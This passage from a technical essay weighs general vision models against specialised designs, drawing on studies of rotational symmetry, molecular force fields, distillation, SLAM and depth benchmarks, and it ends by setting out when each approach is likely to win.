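With standard training, the specialised network led the plain one by 4 points, but with everything added it trailed by 2.5. Over the six-row sequence, the plain network gained 9.0 points and the specialised one only 2.3. This is the pattern Sutton describes, and it didn't take web-scale data, since the largest of the added datasets has about 5,000 scans.

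Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026), in *Benefit of Structured Representations*, measured how much data it takes for a built-in assumption to stop being useful. They modified a convolutional network so that rotating the input image by 90 degrees rearranges the network's internal features in a predictable way. The network then doesn't have to learn separately what an object looks like in each of the four orientations, and it needs a sixth of the parameters. They trained both this network and the ordinary version from scratch on nine datasets of 3,300 to 262,000 images.

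The modified network was more accurate on all nine, by 10.26 points on average. Its advantage shrank steadily as datasets grew, by 9.72 points for every tenfold increase in images:

advantage = 52.74 − 9.72 × log₁₀(number of images)

The line reaches zero at about 267,000 images. That estimate is rough, because it comes from only nine datasets and they differ in more than size. But ImageNet has about five times as many images, and when both networks were pretrained on it, the ordinary one finished 2.84 points ahead. Built-in knowledge about rotation helped a lot when training from scratch but made results worse when starting from a pretrained network.

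Oddly, the assumption helped most where it seemed least relevant. It raised accuracy by 28 points on photographs of aircraft, which are nearly always the same way up, but by less than 2 points on tissue samples, which have no right way up. The advantage seems to come from learning efficiently from few examples, whether or not the pictures appear in every orientation.

The best evidence against the third premise comes from outside vision. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained networks to predict the energy of a molecule and the forces on its atoms. If the molecule rotates, its energy stays the same and the forces rotate with it. They compared four designs, from one with no built-in symmetry to one with a very detailed version of it, on up to 34 million molecules. The error fell as a power of training compute, with an exponent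 of 0.14 for the plainest design and 0.40 for the most elaborate. Ten times the compute therefore removed about 28 percent of the error for the plainest design and 60 percent for the most elaborate, so the benefit of built-in knowledge grew with scale.

That result is limited to models that fit on one graphics chip, and the comparison left out ordinary transformers, which were unstable when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tried to enlarge them. Developers of the largest scientific models have mostly chosen against built-in symmetry. According to *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026), AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, abandoned the built-in symmetry of AlphaFold 2. Several later projects did the same, because training on rotated copies of the data gave similar results with simpler code and less computation. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine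 Learning* (2026), a tutorial, adds that in industry the scarcest resource is often the time people spend developing and debugging a model.

Rotational symmetry holds exactly for molecules, whereas the assumption that nearby points belong together is only usually true. This difference might explain why symmetry kept helping and local attention did not, although two cases are too few to be sure.

Shangzhe Wu of Cambridge and Jiajun Wu of Stanford, who also contributed to the white paper, reject the idea that researchers must choose between built-in structure and none. They want vision systems to recover the objects in a scene, their parts, materials and joints, and how they respond to a push. A video model that draws a convincing falling cup has learned what falling cups look like, but it may not represent mass or friction. The usual objection to structured methods is that they don't scale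 because people have to put the structure in by hand. Wu and Wu answer that the problem is how researchers obtain the structure, and that a system could learn it from large amounts of data.

Wu and Wu's most concrete proposal is to use coding agents. An agent writes a program that describes an object, such as a cabinet with a hinged door, runs it, compares the result with the picture, and corrects the program. Agents have already produced moving 3D objects in hundreds of categories this way. This is a form of search, one of Sutton's two general methods, so the proposal agrees with the Bitter Lesson more than it first appears to. Wu and Wu admit that today's agents depend heavily on concepts supplied by people and perform worse as researchers remove them. They also leave open whether the same structure might eventually emerge from predicting pixels.

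### Specialised by training data

A model can also be specialised only because its training examples all come from one task. Such models still beat Vision Banana on two segmentation tests. But this advantage belongs to whoever owns the examples, who could also use them to fine-tune a general model.

David Fouhey, who builds vision systems for scientists, describes fields where nobody can collect more examples. A biologist who wants to know how climate change has altered animals' bodies can't go back to 1970 and gather more specimens. Solar physicists often have light from a single angle at a single time. Simulation doesn't fill the gap, because scientists usually can't yet model the phenomena worth new observations well. Sutton assumes that compute will grow, but the data in these fields won't grow with it.

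However, scarce data doesn't necessarily favour a specialised design. On the tissue samples in the rotation study, built-in symmetry raised the ordinary network's accuracy from 83.2 to 85.0 percent, whereas pretraining on ImageNet's everyday photographs raised it to 90.4 percent. On the smallest dataset, of cat and dog breeds, pretraining raised accuracy from 56 to 96 percent, though some of that gain may come from the many dog photographs in ImageNet.

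Fouhey's stronger point is that scientists often have no correct answers to check results against, and their instruments add patterns of their own. The Sun really does oscillate with periods of 5 minutes and 11 years, but researchers have also found false signals at 160 minutes and 24 hours. In Fouhey's experience, models learn the real and the false patterns equally well. Removing the false patterns takes people who understand the instrument. A larger model trained on the same contaminated data would only reproduce those patterns more faithfully.

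### Specialised by being small

Many specialists exist because they are fast and cheap to run. The hypothetical general model needs 4,096 billion parameters to match the specialist. At two operations per parameter per token and 1,000 tokens per image, it uses 8 × 10¹⁵ operations per image. A specialist with 100 million parameters uses 2 × 10¹¹, about 41,000 times fewer. Cheaper compute cuts both costs by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same, although the larger model's cost may eventually become too small to matter.

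Distillation lets a developer have some of both. To make a small model that outlines parcels on a conveyor belt, for example, a developer could:

1. Record a million pictures from cameras above the belt, without labelling them.
2. Ask a large general model to outline the parcels in each picture.
3. Train a small network on the pictures and outlines, along with any outlines that people have drawn by hand.
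4. Install the small network and stop using the large one.

A camera recording 30 frames per second takes a million pictures in just over nine hours. Labelling a training set of a million images therefore takes no more runs of the large model than running it on every frame from the belt camera for one working shift. After that, only the small network has to run.

Distillation works well for general-purpose encoders such as DINOv3. A student that only has to outline parcels needs less of its teacher's knowledge, so it can probably be much smaller. It will do badly on anything absent from its training images, and it will copy its teacher's systematic mistakes, such as always missing transparent packaging, unless hand-drawn labels correct them.

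A student network can do better than its teacher if it has another source of information. In the Volt experiments, half of the training signal came from the correct labels and half from the predictions of a convolutional network that scored lower than Volt. Copying this weaker teacher still raised Volt's score by 2.1 points, because the teacher's predictions reflect the assumption that nearby points belong together, which Yilmaz and colleagues left out of Volt's design.

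Small models can also improve without copying. *Déjà View* (2026) describes a 3D reconstruction model that starts from the features of DINOv2, a general encoder, and runs them repeatedly through a single block of layers. The model matched or beat much larger models on five benchmarks with a fraction of their parameters and similar or less computation. Users can run fewer passes for speed or more for accuracy, but performance eventually collapses beyond the number of passes used in training.

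Specialised designs aren't always faster, though. The larger version of Volt ran twice as fast as PTv3 and used 38 percent less memory, despite having more parameters, because chips and software are now highly tuned for standard attention. Andrew Davison of Imperial College London, another contributor to the white paper, expects processors to become large collections of simple cores, each with its own memory, and algorithms suited to such chips to win. He calls this a bitter lesson too, and it could favour different methods from the ones that run fast today.

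### Specialised by measurable precision

Some users need a measurement with a reliable estimate of its error. One example is Davison's field, SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping), in which a robot has to work out where it is while mapping a place it has never seen, without letting small errors add up. According to Davison, the best methods for localisation and for sparse maps, which record only selected points, are still mostly hand-designed algorithms based on geometry and probability. Dense maps use a mixture of designed and learned parts.

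Structure from motion is the related problem of recovering the camera positions and the 3D shape of a scene from a set of photographs. The classical method matches points across the photographs, then uses bundle adjustment to shift all the cameras and 3D points together until each point lines up as closely as possible with the pixels where it appeared. A feed-forward network gives its answer in one pass, without this correction.

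*Benchmarking Efficient & Effective Camera Pose Estimation Strategies for Novel View Synthesis* (Meza, Oswald and Sattler, 2026) compared feed-forward networks with classical methods. The networks were far faster but significantly less accurate. The best compromise used a network to estimate the camera positions, then matched points only between photographs taken close together, and finished with bundle adjustment. Using fewer points per picture also made classical methods much faster, with little loss of accuracy. SIFT, which Sutton listed among the discarded ideas of early vision, still did better than some learned alternatives.

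Geometry has lasted longer in vision than hand-written knowledge did in chess or speech. One reason is that the rule for how a camera projects a point onto its sensor is very nearly exact. Another is that bundle adjustment can use more compute, because the computer searches for the solution that best fits the equations its designers supplied. In satellite imaging, *GeoRay* (2026) compares a fast network with a specialised method that fits a new 3D model to every scene. On three sites, the fitted models had an error of 1.68 metres and the network had an error of 3.21 metres, but fitting took about 100 times as much computation.

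Davison doubts that the contest between learned and designed systems matters much, because he expects the two to merge until it is hard to tell them apart. They have begun to merge in *VGGT-SLAM 2.0* (2026), which combines VGGT, a learned 3D model, with tools from classical SLAM. It runs in real time on a wheeled robot's own computer and has 23 percent less error than its predecessor on a standard indoor test.

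Learned models are also improving on their own. *SpatialArena* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scored 52 models by the same rules on 23 public datasets and 30 large, new laser-scanned scenes. Models that recover cameras, depth and 3D structure together matched the specialists in single-image depth on the public data and beat them when the new scenes were included. On video, their error was half that of the best dedicated depth model. Vision-language models were improving fastest on single images but remained far behind because their distance estimates were imprecise and changed from frame to frame. The winning models were more general than a depth estimator but more specialised than a chat model, which suggests that specialists with the narrowest tasks are most at risk.

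The same study gives reason for caution about reported accuracy. Errors in single-image depth were three to four times higher on the newly scanned scenes than on public benchmarks, where the best error had fallen only from 5.5 to 4.9 percent in two years and the problem looked nearly solved. Scoring also affects the reported error. Most models predict depth without a known scale, so the evaluator has to stretch each prediction to fit the truth, and a poor choice of fit nearly tripled one model's error.

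Classical methods don't guarantee their own accuracy either. *Hold-Out Self-Validation Cannot Certify the Accuracy of Photogrammetric Reconstructions* (2026) found vertical shifts of 1.5 to 1.9 metres in eight 3D reconstructions of a site with surveyed reference points. Once the researchers removed the shift, errors were 8 to 13 centimetres, so most of the error was in position rather than shape. A surveyor needs independent reference points whichever method produced the model. The classical method's advantage is that people can inspect its steps and trace a large error to its source.

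### When each side should win

A general model should win when the task depends on knowing what things are or understanding a request in words, and the images resemble those on the web. It should also win when a specialist's lead comes from an assumption that is only approximately true and a pretrained network is available, since the rotation study suggests that a few hundred thousand images can erase such a lead. In both cases, the user needs enough computing power, and occasional mistakes must do little harm or be easy to notice.

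Specialised methods should win when a device has to process every frame quickly on little power, when the problem's equations are nearly exact and a computer can search for the solution that fits them, or when users must be able to check how large the error is. They should also keep their lead in sciences where images are unusual and scarce, at least until someone shows that a general model can separate the signal from instrument artefacts. If the general model's error floor is above the specialised method's error, more scaling of the same kind won't let it catch up.

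In the invented example with the lowest floor, the specialist stays ahead for 3.4 years without any further work. That is long enough to justify a product, but too short for a researcher who hopes the method will last a career. The labelled examples and test procedures would probably outlast the network, because a developer needs them to distil its replacement and to check whether the replacement is better.
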